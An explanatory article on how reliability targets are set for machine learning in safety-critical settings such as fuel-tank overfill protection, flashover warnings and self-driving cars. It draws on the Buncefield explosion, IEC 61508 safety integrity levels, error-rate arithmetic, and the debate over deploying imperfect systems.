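# Reliability requirements for AI in firefighting, industrial plant and other safety-critical uses

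## What makes a use of AI safety-critical

A use of artificial intelligence is safety-critical when a wrong or missing output can lead to death, injury or major damage. Engineers built safety-critical systems long before AI. Examples in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) include fire detection, emergency call systems, railway braking and the control systems of chemical plants. Developers in many of these fields are now using or trying out machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following written rules.

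A learned model can be right nearly all the time and still fail in the few cases where an error is dangerous. Suppose a fire service uses a model to judge from temperature readings whether a burning room is close to flashover, the moment when almost everything in the room that can burn ignites at once. Most readings come from rooms nowhere near that point. The model can get all of those right and still fail to warn a crew in a room that is about to flash over. Fuel tanks are similar, since their levels are safe most of the time. How reliable such a model has to be depends on what people use it for and what happens when it is wrong.

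### Harm, hazard and demand

An accident that involved no AI illustrates most of the terms needed to discuss safety-critical uses. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank had two devices to prevent overfilling. A gauge measured the fuel level, displayed it on a control-room screen and set off alarms at three heights. An independent switch above those heights was supposed to close the pipeline valves automatically.

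*Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (the two responsible British regulators), describes how a petrol tank overflowed after its gauge stuck at 03:05. The reading stayed below all three alarm levels while the tank kept filling, so the supervisors, who relied on the alarms, had no warning. A safety switch also failed because its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and nobody on site knew that. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. The vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:01, injuring over 40 people and starting a fire that burned for five days. According to the report, the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The last time, it was stuck for about two and a half hours before the tank overflowed, roughly 0.1% of the time since the tank had come back from maintenance.

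*Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Buncefield caused every kind of harm in that definition, including environmental damage from firefighting chemicals that got into the chalk aquifer under the site.

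A *hazard* is a condition that can, but need not, lead to harm, such as an overfilled tank or a room about to flash over. Petrol overflowed from Tank 912 for 24 minutes before it ignited, and the spark probably came from the firewater pump, which started when the fire alarm went off. With some wind and no spark, the same hazard might have led only to an expensive clean-up.

*Risk* combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the functional safety standard IEC 61508, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. An interlock stops the blade when someone lifts the cover to clean it. If the interlock fails, the operator might get a bruise or lose a hand. Staff might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The interlock has to be more dependable if the possible injury is worse or if staff lift the cover more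 often.

*Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context. A fire crew will enter a burning house to look for a child at a risk that nobody would accept for a routine inspection of the same house. ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system still carries some risk. The National Academies committee describes setting the tolerable level as a decision for engineers, companies, regulators and the public together, and points out that setting it too low holds back new technology. If firefighters would otherwise have no flashover warning, rejecting an imperfect one leaves them exposed to the original danger.

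A *safety-critical function* is a task whose failure can lead to death, injury or major damage. Closing the valves on an overfilling tank is one example. Many such functions work by bringing about a *safe state*, a condition that removes the danger, such as a closed valve, a stopped blade or a crew outside the building. A safe state protects against a particular hazard and may not protect against others. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2016) gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but must open anywhere if passengers have to evacuate. Likewise, withdrawing a fire crew protects the crew but not a person trapped upstairs.

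A *demand* is an occasion on which the dangerous condition arises and the safety function has to act. For the switch on Tank 912, the demand occurred when the petrol reached the switch's set height. A *miss* is a failure to warn or act on a demand. A *false alarm* is a warning or action when no danger is present, as when a camera system reports steam as smoke or a switch shuts the pipeline while the tank is half empty. Designers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, for example by lowering the threshold at which a model warns, which leads to fewer misses and more false alarms.

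A protective device may go years without being needed, so its failures are easy to overlook. Contractors fitted the switch on Tank 912 in July 2004, and it looked the same in service whether or not it could work. Its fault was also what engineers call a *systematic failure*, one that comes from the design, data or specification and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Replacing a worn contact fixes a random failure, but a new switch of the same design could have failed in the same way if it was left without its padlock after a test.

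### Reliability is a different thing from safety

*Reliability* in engineering is the probability that something does what its specification requires, over a stated time and under stated conditions. Safety concerns harm, and Leveson argues that engineers often confuse the two. Her example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the landing legs unfolded during descent, they produced some spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated those signals as proof of touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the descent engines, so the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both worked, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact. More reliable software built to the same requirements would still have shut off the engines too early.

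Conversely, a system can be safe even if its parts are unreliable. The textbook chapter *Safety*, from a Carnegie Mellon book on machine learning in software products, borrows another of Leveson's examples, a pressure tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve that releases gas before the pressure gets that high can make the tank safe even with thinner, less reliable walls. The chapter recommends treating every machine learning model as an unreliable component and building the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes don't cause accidents. Better accuracy reduces the chances of an accident, but it doesn't make the remaining mistakes less harmful.

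Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". This is convincing for a system that has another job, such as landing on Mars or making chemicals, but less clear-cut for a device that exists only to protect. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she allows an exception for systems whose only goal is safety, and the switch on Tank 912 comes close to being one. The valves would have closed if the switch had worked the one time it was needed. For a device like that, safety depends mostly on how often it works when needed, as long as its specification suits the hazard. A switch set too high on the tank would work as specified but close the valves too late.

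In the same column, Leveson goes further and urges engineers to stop basing their confidence on probabilistic estimates of safety. She writes that for virtually every accident she has examined, the system's risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Her sample consists of systems that had accidents, so it doesn't show how often such assessments turn out right. It is still good reason to ask what an estimate leaves out. Leveson lists the usual omissions as faulty software requirements, human decisions, and sound components that interact badly. Functional safety standards still grade safety functions by how unlikely a dangerous failure has to be, as IEC 61508 does with its four safety integrity levels.

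### What a learned model is

IEC can specify what its blade guard must do in one sentence: when the cover lifts by 5 millimetres or more, the motor loses power and the brake stops the blade within one second. Nobody can write such a sentence for a camera system that recognises smoke. A *learned model* is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them. To train one, developers collect images and label each as smoke or no smoke. An algorithm then changes the numbers, step by step, to reduce a score of the model's errors on those images. Nobody specifies which patterns of light and dark count as smoke, and developers use learning because they can't. A tester can therefore compare the model's outputs with the labels, but has no rule that determines the right output for every possible image. ISO/IEC lists this lack of a prior specification among the problems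 of checking AI systems, and warns that training data without the important cases will produce an incorrect model.

The National Academies committee describes an error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, as excellent for machine learning, whereas existing safety engineering standards support critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The committee considers that gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose, because one rate is for mislabelled photographs and the other is for failures of a complete subsystem. A model also seldom has to meet the whole requirement by itself. Its share depends on what else could keep a wrong output from causing harm.

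### From adviser to last protection

Leveson observes in her column that software releases no energy. It does harm through the equipment it drives or the people who act on its output. AI uses can therefore be sorted by what a wrong output can do.

| Role of the AI system | Fire example | Plant example | What can still stop a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs a person | Marks possible smoke on a camera image | Estimates the level in a tank | The person, other instruments, automatic protection |
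| Recommends an action | Advises a commander to withdraw a crew | Suggests a lower feed rate for a reactor | The person who decides, automatic protection |
| Controls a process | Runs the fans that clear smoke from a tunnel | Moves valves to hold a temperature | Automatic protection, or an operator who notices in time |
| Is the last protection | Triggers the extinguishing system in an unstaffed room | Closes the inlet valve on an overfilling tank | Nothing |

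The required reliability rises from the top of the table to the bottom because fewer chances remain to catch a mistake. In an invented example, a tank comes close to overfilling ten times a year, and its owner may tolerate one overflow in 1,000 years. If a model only displays the level, and the operators and a separate switch together catch 999 of every 1,000 of its misses, the model can miss one event in ten. That is one miss a year, which leads to one overflow in 1,000 years. Suppose the model instead recommends what to do, and the operators and switch catch only 99 of every 100 misses because the operators are used to following it. The model can then miss only one event in 100. If the model is itself the last protection, it can miss no more than one in 10,000.

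A model that controls a process also needs a stricter standard because its errors create hazards, whereas a model that only advises may fail to report a hazard with another cause, such as a rising level. Each time a controller misjudges a valve, it places a new demand on any protection behind it.

The severity of a possible accident matters as well as the software's role. The US military's system safety standard, as quoted and summarised by the software-testing company LDRA, sorts software into five categories by how much control it has over hardware, from autonomous control down to no effect on safety. It combines these with four categories of severity to set the minimum rigour for development. Under a scheme like this, software that only advises the operators of a toxic process can require more rigorous development than software that fully controls something harmless.

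A system's official role can also differ from its real one. Officially, the Buncefield gauge only informed people, but the supervisors had nothing to check it against, so when it was wrong, they were wrong too. They could not see the flow rates in two of the three pipelines that fed the site, and shortly before the explosion the flow in one of those two rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. The display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of other windows on the only screen. In practice, the switch that backed up the gauge was not an independent safeguard either. According to the Competent Authority, the site depended more on the switch because of the gauge's failings, and more on the gauge because the switch was so often out of action.

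Labelling a system "advisory" does not exempt it from safety requirements. IEC includes decision-support tools among safety-related systems wherever erroneous results affect safety, and it treats any critical action by a human operator as part of the system. Having a person act on the model's output lowers the reliability the model needs only if that person has information from another source and enough time to use it. An incident commander standing outside a burning building cannot feel the heat in the room where the crew is working. Unless the crew or a second instrument reports danger, the commander is likely to take the absence of a flashover warning to mean that the room is safe.

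## How the required reliability is set

Engineers set the required reliability of a safety function by starting from the accident it is meant to prevent. They estimate how often the accident would happen without the function and decide how often they can tolerate it. The function must then be reliable enough to bring the accident rate down to that level. The general standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries and fuel depots.

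Teams in process plants often calculate the required reliability with *layers of protection analysis*. They list every layer of protection between an initial fault and the accident, then multiply the layers' chances of failure. After Buncefield, British regulators, fuel companies and trade unions worked out common rules for this analysis. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) sets out the rules for petrol tank overflows.

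### From a hazard to a number

The team starts by describing the hazard and the harm it could cause. It often uses a hazard and operability study, in which people who know the plant go through it part by part and ask what would happen if a flow, level or temperature were wrong. Before Buncefield, a team assessing a petrol tank might well have described the harm as a flash fire that killed one person at the depot. The Process Safety Leadership Group now recommends assuming an explosion that kills everyone within 250 metres of the tank, except those in buildings designed to withstand it.

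Next, the team estimates how often demands arise. Demands on overfill protection can come from faulty equipment, people's mistakes or events elsewhere, such as a refinery that keeps pumping after the depot has asked it to stop. For mistakes, the team multiplies the number of times people do the task each year by the chance of getting it wrong. In an invented example, workers route 100 deliveries a year and send one in 1,000 to a tank that is already nearly full. There are therefore 0.1 demands a year on the tank's protection, or one every ten years.

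The team also needs a tolerable frequency for the accident. Suppose the tank's owner settles on 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years. In an industry with 20,000 such tanks, this target would allow an average of one accident a year.

The team can then count the risk reduction from other protections. In the example, an operator at the tank hears a high-level alarm and can stop the delivery, but fails to do so one time in ten. That leaves 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 overfills a year, or one a century, for the automatic safety function to prevent.

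The function has to provide the rest of the reduction. Its *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that it fails when a demand arises. Guidance from the IEC, which the controls manufacturer Omron reprints in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* (2025), gives the basic relation:

hazard rate = demand rate × PFD

With a tolerable hazard rate of 0.00005 and a demand rate of 0.01, the PFD can be at most 0.005, which means the function may fail on no more than one demand in 200.

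Suppose the owner instead uses a learned model that estimates the level from several sensors and closes the inlet valve. The model misses 8 dangerous overfills in 100. The accident frequency is then 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008 a year, or one accident in 1,250 years, which is 16 times the tolerable frequency. Even a model that missed one overfill in 200 would fall short, because the sensors and the valve can fail too. If together they fail on one demand in 400, the model can miss at most one in 400.

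For a real tank, the team repeats the calculation for every initiating event and adds up the results:

accident frequency = the sum, over all initiating events, of (frequency of the event × chance that the conditions for an overflow are present × PFD of each protection × chance that the overflow causes the harm)

One condition for an overflow is that the tank is filling, since a stuck gauge is dangerous only then. The last factor covers things like weather and ignition. The example above leaves it out and counts every overflow as an accident. If the team could show that only one overflow in ten would ignite, the function could be allowed to fail on up to one demand in 20. If instead the team had overlooked mistakes that make demands ten times as frequent, the limit would be one in 2,000.

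Teams do make such errors. UKOPA (2008), a draft paper from the British association of pipeline operators, reports that regulators found fundamental errors in a sample of the assessments that companies made after Buncefield. The Process Safety Leadership Group reports that a review for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that companies had missed some initiating events and so may have underestimated the demands. These findings support Leveson's distrust of such estimates, but the reviewers could find the gaps because the companies had written their assumptions down.

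### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four bands called *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The table below gives each band's limits from the 2010 edition, as reproduced by the testing company Intertek (2026), with the hourly failure rates converted into average hours between dangerous failures.

| Level | PFD, for functions that rarely have to act | Hours per dangerous failure, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
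|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 million to 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 million to 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 100 million to 1 billion |

A function that is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 200 needs safety integrity level (SIL) 2. The model that misses 8 overfills in 100 has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.08, which is near the least reliable end of the SIL 1 range.

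Probability of failure on demand (PFD) suits a function that may sit idle for years, and IEC 61508 uses it where demands come no more than once a year. A controller that holds a reactor at a safe temperature works all the time, and any dangerous failure creates a hazard straight away. For such functions, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. The two scales roughly agree for a function that faces one demand a year. With a PFD of 0.01, it fails about once in a century, or roughly once in a million hours.

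An hourly failure limit is very strict for a model that makes many decisions an hour. A controller that sets a valve position every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If a single bad decision is enough to cause danger, the controller can make at most one bad decision in 360 million and still meet the weakest SIL 1 rate.

Aviation has one of the strictest targets. Certification authorities expect any failure condition that would be catastrophic for a large passenger aircraft to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying. This rate is at the strictest end of the SIL 4 band.

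### Which protections count

The multiplication in the tank example is valid only if the credit the team gives each protection is justified. The Process Safety Leadership Group allows credit for a protection only if it can prevent the accident by itself, is independent of the initial fault and of the other protections, and can be checked regularly. A level alarm alone does not qualify, because someone must also know what to do when it sounds and have a working valve and enough time. A model that detects an overfill but cannot stop it does not qualify alone either.

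The group also caps the credit. An operator's response to an alarm from the ordinary control system can count for at most a tenfold reduction, which the operator in the example already gets. Assessors cannot assume that the ordinary control system has a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, even if its records suggest a lower rate. Instrumented protection that does not comply with IEC 61511 can count for at most a tenfold reduction.

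A learned model developed outside the standard would be subject to that last limit, however well it scored in tests, but it could still be useful. If the model that misses 8 overfills in 100 gets credit for a tenfold reduction, a separate conventional switch with a PFD of 0.05 can provide the remaining reduction, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005. The switch then needs only SIL 1. This calculation holds only if the model and the switch fail independently. If both read the same sensor or close the same valve, one fault can disable them together, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

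Tank 912 at Buncefield had this weakness. All three level alarms took their readings from the gauge, so none of them could count as protection against a stuck gauge. If the demands in the worked example came from gauge failures, the operator's tenfold reduction would no longer apply, and the switch would be allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, which is a SIL 3 requirement.

The demand rate would have been wrong as well. The gauge failed 14 times in just over three months, a rate of about 50 failures a year. The first 13 failures did not lead to an overflow, but a team that had assumed one dangerous failure in 11 years would have badly underestimated how much the site needed the switch.

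### A protection that had already failed

The switch on Tank 912 had a test lever with three positions. The Competent Authority explains that the lever had to be horizontal in normal use. Raising it simulated a full tank and set off the alarm circuit to check that it worked. Lowering it disabled the switch, a position included only because the manufacturer also sold the design for detecting low fuel levels, which this tank did not need. The contractors who installed the switch left out the padlock that held the lever horizontal, apparently because they thought it was only for preventing tampering. Without the padlock, the switch could pass its test and then stop working when the tester let go of the lever and it dropped to the low position.

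Testing matters because a protective device can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a switch develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, or 0.02 times a year, and staff test it every year. A fault will go unnoticed for half a year on average, so the switch is out of action for about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of the time, which is its PFD. Testing every six months halves the PFD to 0.005, the figure required in the worked example. But the calculation assumes that a test finds any fault and leaves the switch working. More frequent tests would not have helped on Tank 912, because they would have given staff more chances to leave the lever in the wrong position.

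The original switch on Tank 912, which was built in the early 1980s, was worse in that nobody could test it, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The site also used tanks that people knew lacked working protection. By the first week of April 2004, staff knew that the switch then on Tank 912 did not work, but the tank stayed in use and did not get a new switch until 1 July. Three months without a working switch gives an average PFD of about 0.25 for the year, even if the switch is perfect for the other nine. Another busy petrol tank had no such switch for at least nine months. The control-room screen showed an emergency stop button that was supposed to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know that.

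### Why a SIL is more than a number

The calculation with 0.02 faults a year covers random hardware faults, which occur when parts wear out or break. Engineers can estimate how often this happens from records of similar parts. A systematic failure, such as the misleading test lever, has no such failure rate.

Functional safety standards limit systematic failures mainly by prescribing how developers work, with stricter methods at higher SILs. The control-system manufacturer ABB tells its customers that they need far more than a calculated failure rate to show that a function meets its SIL. The function must also meet architectural requirements, such as having enough backup hardware, and have enough *systematic capability*, a grade for how well its developers have guarded against built-in mistakes.

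Developers of ordinary software write a specification, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and analyse the code for errors. These methods fit learned models badly. The National Academies committee explains that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. The committee concludes that the usual code checks may not be enough, and that developers would have to rely more on checks during use and on estimates of the model's uncertainty.

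Existing functional safety standards also do not cover the extra steps that a plant would need if it put AI inside a safety function. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) lists these steps, which include preparing the data, training the model, watching for changes in its inputs and deciding when to retrain it. Some of the standards' methods may still help, and committees are working on requirements for AI. The three researchers expect AI inside a plant's safety functions only in rare cases.

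It can still make sense to give a learned model a PFD. Its faults are fixed, but dangerous situations arrive more or less at random, and the model will get some of them wrong. If it misses 8 in 100 overfills at a particular tank, its PFD there is 0.08. That figure depends on the tank as much as on the model, so a new pump or a dirty sensor could change it. Showing a PFD as low as 0.005 also takes hundreds of realistic test demands without a miss.

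The prescribed methods are indirect evidence too, because following them makes built-in mistakes less likely but doesn't show how many remain. An assessor can combine this evidence with test results for a conventional program, but has to rely much more on the tests for a learned model.

Duplicating the model does not help either, because two copies fed the same readings will miss the same overfills.

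### Who decides what is tolerable

In Britain, the company that runs a hazardous site does the analysis, and the regulator publishes guidance and examines the result. A table from the Process Safety Leadership Group, based on HSE guidance, sets frequency limits according to how many people an accident could kill. The risk is "broadly acceptable" if an accident that could kill one person is expected less than once in 100,000 years, or one that could kill between 11 and 50 people less than once in 10 million years. More frequent accidents, up to one in 10,000 years in either case, are tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The tank owner's target of one accident in 20,000 years falls in this range.

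Reducing a risk as low as reasonably practicable means adding safeguards until the cost and trouble of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Ladkin (2008) notes that English law requires this, and that HSE uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system has achieved it. An owner who has already met a target frequency, such as one accident in 20,000 years, therefore still has to fit a cheap extra alarm if it would make the accident much rarer.

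Some of the limits have no agreed value. The Process Safety Leadership Group quotes HSE's position that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it could happen at a site more than once in 5,000 years. But Britain had no national figure for the level at which the combined risk to the public from a whole site becomes broadly acceptable, so each company had to propose one and agree it with the regulator. Published criteria for environmental damage had less standing than those for deaths.

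After an accident, a court may have to decide whether a company did enough. After a jury trial, a court convicted Hertfordshire Oil Storage, the company responsible for Tank 912, of failing to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. The Process Safety Leadership Group treats that duty as equivalent to ALARP. The court fined the company £1 million on that charge. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The judge said the failings had more to do with slackness and complacency than with cost cutting.

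In the tank example, ALARP could be a reason for or against using the learned model. A model that misses 8 overfills in 100 is not good enough to be the only automatic protection, and saving money would not justify choosing it over an affordable switch that works better. But if the tank already has a sound switch, and the model is cheap, independent of the switch and raises few false alarms, the owner may need a good reason not to add the model.

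## What average accuracy leaves out

A model's *accuracy* is the share of cases it gets right. Every case counts equally, so accuracy depends mostly on common situations and hardly at all on rare, dangerous ones.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Suppose an engineer sorts everything a model meets into kinds of situation, such as an empty room, a room with cooking smoke and a room close to flashover. The model's accuracy is then

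accuracy = the sum, over all kinds of situation, of (share of situations that are of this kind × accuracy in this kind)

If one situation in 10,000 is a room close to flashover, a model that recognises all of these rooms has an average accuracy only 0.01 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical model that recognises none. A developer could more than make up for missing them all by getting two more ordinary rooms right in every 10,000 situations.

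Average accuracy depends on the *operating conditions*, meaning the situations in which a system is used and how often each occurs, so the same model has a different accuracy in a steel mill than in an office. The Carnegie Mellon chapter *Safety* recommends building separate test sets for rare cases because ordinary test sets contain very few of them. A tester can fill such a set with as many near-flashover rooms as the budget allows, however rare they are in practice.

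### Two detectors

Suppose three detectors each assess 1,000,000 situations a year, of which 100 are dangerous. Detector A makes 1,000 errors and detector B makes 2,000. The third never raises an alarm, so it makes only 100 errors and has the highest average accuracy, but it misses every dangerous situation.

*Recall* is the share of dangerous situations in which the detector raises an alarm. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are real.

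| Detector | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 950 | 99.9% | 50% | 5% |
| B | 1 | 1,999 | 99.8% | 99% | 4.7% |
| Never alarms | 100 | 0 | 99.99% | 0% | No alarms |

The useless device has the highest accuracy and B has the lowest, yet B misses only one danger, while A misses 50. Recall is the measure closest to the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If everything else in the safety function works, the PFD is 1 minus the recall, or 0.5 for A and 0.01 for B. A is far too unreliable even for SIL 1, while B is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

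B's weakness is its precision. Only about one in 21 of its alarms is real, even though it raises a false alarm in only one of every 500 safe situations. This is because of the *base rate*, the share of all situations that are dangerous. There are 9,999 safe situations for every dangerous one, so B's small error rate in safe situations produces many more false alarms than real ones. For half of B's alarms to be real, it could raise no more than 99 false alarms a year, or about one in 10,000 safe situations.

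Precision measured in a laboratory can therefore be misleading. If a tester used equal numbers of dangerous and safe cases, the unchanged detector B would have a precision of 99.8%.

False alarms also do harm. B raises nearly six alarms a day, but only about two a week are real. If each alarm stops a fuel delivery for half an hour, the false ones stop pumping for about 1,000 hours a year. If each alarm pulls a fire crew out of a building, a false one can lead to the death of someone still inside. Operators may also stop trusting an alarm that is nearly always false, and then B's high recall does little good.

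### Weighing errors by their severity

One way to compare the detectors is to give each kind of error a cost and add up the losses:

yearly loss = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

If a miss costs £1 million on average and a false alarm £1,000, A's errors cost £50.95 million a year, B's cost about £3 million, and those of the device that never alarms cost £100 million. The ranking depends on the ratio between the two costs. If a miss costs less than 19 times as much as a false alarm, the owner would do best with no alarms at all. B has 49 fewer misses than A and 1,049 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss costs more than about 21 times as much as a false alarm, and an explosion like Buncefield costs vastly more than 21 interrupted deliveries.

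Misses also differ among themselves, because not every overfill ends in an explosion. A fuller version gives each kind of situation its own severity:

expected loss = the sum, over all kinds of situation, of (frequency × chance of an error × severity of the harm)

Choosing a model by its accuracy treats a missed explosion and an unnecessary alarm as equally bad. This implicitly places a value on injury and death, so it doesn't avoid the objection people may have to putting a price on them. People can reasonably disagree about the figures.

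### When the danger causes the failure

These calculations have to use the chance of an error in the kind of situation being assessed. An average over all situations can be badly wrong if the same cause produces both the danger and the failure.

Thick smoke can blind a camera that watches for signs of flashover, and a room close to flashover is often full of smoke. Suppose the camera takes 1,000,000 readings a year, 100 of them in dangerous conditions, and smoke blinds it in 1,000, an average failure rate of 0.1%. If 60 of the 100 dangerous readings are among those 1,000, the camera fails on 60% of dangerous readings, which is 600 times its average rate. If the failures were unrelated to the fire, it would miss a dangerous reading about once in ten years.

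Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, calculated how much the chance of an accident depends on where failures occur. Their mathematical model of a self-driving car has eight states, defined by whether the car is on open road or at an intersection, whether it is moving faster or slower than 15 metres a second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. Only the four braking states can lead to an accident. They used recordings of human driving to estimate how often a car moves from one state to another. They then assumed a chance that the car overlooks a hazard when it enters a braking state, and calculated the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of non-stop driving.

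When the car could overlook one hazard in 1,000 in any of the braking states, the probability of a serious accident was 0.1% and that of a minor one 0.12%. When it could overlook one in 10,000, both probabilities fell to about a tenth of those values. The researchers also confined the failures to a single braking state and made the car's perception perfect in the other three. Failures at low speed then led to no serious accidents, but only because the model defines every slow accident as minor. At high speed, the same failure rate caused more harm on open road than at intersections, probably because cars in the recordings began braking at speed 2,870 times on open road and only twice inside an intersection. The researchers conclude that a developer should improve perception in fast, open driving first.

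The researchers chose both failure rates, which they describe as probably very optimistic, so these percentages aren't forecasts for any real car. They also point out that an especially hazardous environment may be especially hard for the car to perceive. A developer who used an average failure rate in such a model would therefore probably underestimate the risk.

### The case for using an imperfect system

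Someone who looks only at the remaining dangerous failures can make the opposite mistake and reject a system that would save lives. If a system causes less total harm than the practice it would replace, people die unnecessarily while regulators wait for a better one.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for the research institute RAND. They compared 500 possible futures, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in the United States in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars have saved 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all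 500 futures, and in most of them it saved more in the near term as well. Part of the reason is that the cars in the model improve by driving, so a delay also slows their improvement. (Kalra's spouse was running a self-driving vehicle company at the time. RAND states that he had no influence on the report, which went through peer review.)

In 2017 nobody could show that driverless cars were safer than human drivers, but there is now good evidence for one company's cars. Researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. The taxis had 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places, and their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*,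 2026). In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Slotkin argues on similar evidence that people judge machines against an idealised human driver, and that this double standard leads to deaths.

The argument is a convincing reply to anyone who demands perfection. It is strongest for a system that adds a warning where there was none and leaves every other protection in place. Even detector A, despite its misses, would then catch 50 dangers a year that nobody caught before. For other uses, the argument's strength depends on what the comparison includes.

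#### Better than what?

Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, asks in slides which human driver a self-driving car should beat. Alcohol and other impairment contribute to 28% of US road deaths. If impaired drivers cover only a small share of all miles, the death rate for everyone else is about a quarter below the average. A car 10% safer than the average would then be more dangerous than an ordinary unimpaired driver. Death rates per mile also differ by a factor of 3.4 between US states. IIHS accounted for location by comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, but in Austin, where it had driven little, its crash rate was 4% higher.

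Current practice may also be the wrong benchmark if a better option is available, such as a sound conventional switch on a fuel tank. Hatlestad (2026) makes a similar objection about roads in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*. Helsinki went a full year without a traffic death, largely by slowing its streets.

RAND's assumption that systems improve with use doesn't hold for every safety function. A car meets other traffic every day, but a tank may have a dangerous overfill only once a century, so a model protecting it can't learn about overfills from operating data from that tank alone. It would need records from thousands of tanks, or realistic tests.

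#### What the total leaves out

Like average accuracy, a total of past crashes can hide a rare kind of situation that a system handles badly. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three had driven into a construction zone on US Route 101. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over similar incidents, but its corrections had not stopped the incidents.

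Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit. That doesn't contradict the department's view, because a road crew may escape injury several times when a car drives into its work area, just as the gauge at Buncefield caused no overflow the first 13 times it stuck. The cars can be safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous to road workers.

The California DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways but left them on ordinary streets, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Regulators therefore have more options than RAND's comparison of early and late introduction suggests. They can allow a system where the evidence for it is good and keep it out of situations it handles badly.

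Crash statistics leave out some harms. The IIHS study covered only collisions, so it omitted cars that blocked emergency vehicles or passed school buses, as Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out. If a parked taxi delays a fire engine and someone dies in the fire as a result, crash statistics would not include that death.

#### New victims

A system that reduces total deaths can still kill people who would have survived under the old practice. Suppose 100 people a year die under current practice and 60 would die under a new system, including 15 who would otherwise have survived. The new system saves 55 people and kills 15 others. Someone who cares only about the total will accept this, but the 15 still have a complaint, particularly if they gain nothing from the system and never agreed to the risk. For example, a flashover warning with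 many false alarms could protect firefighters but cause more residents to die because crews leave rooms too early.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen treat lower total risk as only one of several requirements. They also want developers to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and to avoid driving that would count as negligent in a person. A possible example of shifted risk comes from San Francisco, where 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the fire department happened in the Tenderloin, a poor district (Koopman, separate slides, 2024). Judging whether that share is disproportionate would require knowing how much the cars drove there.

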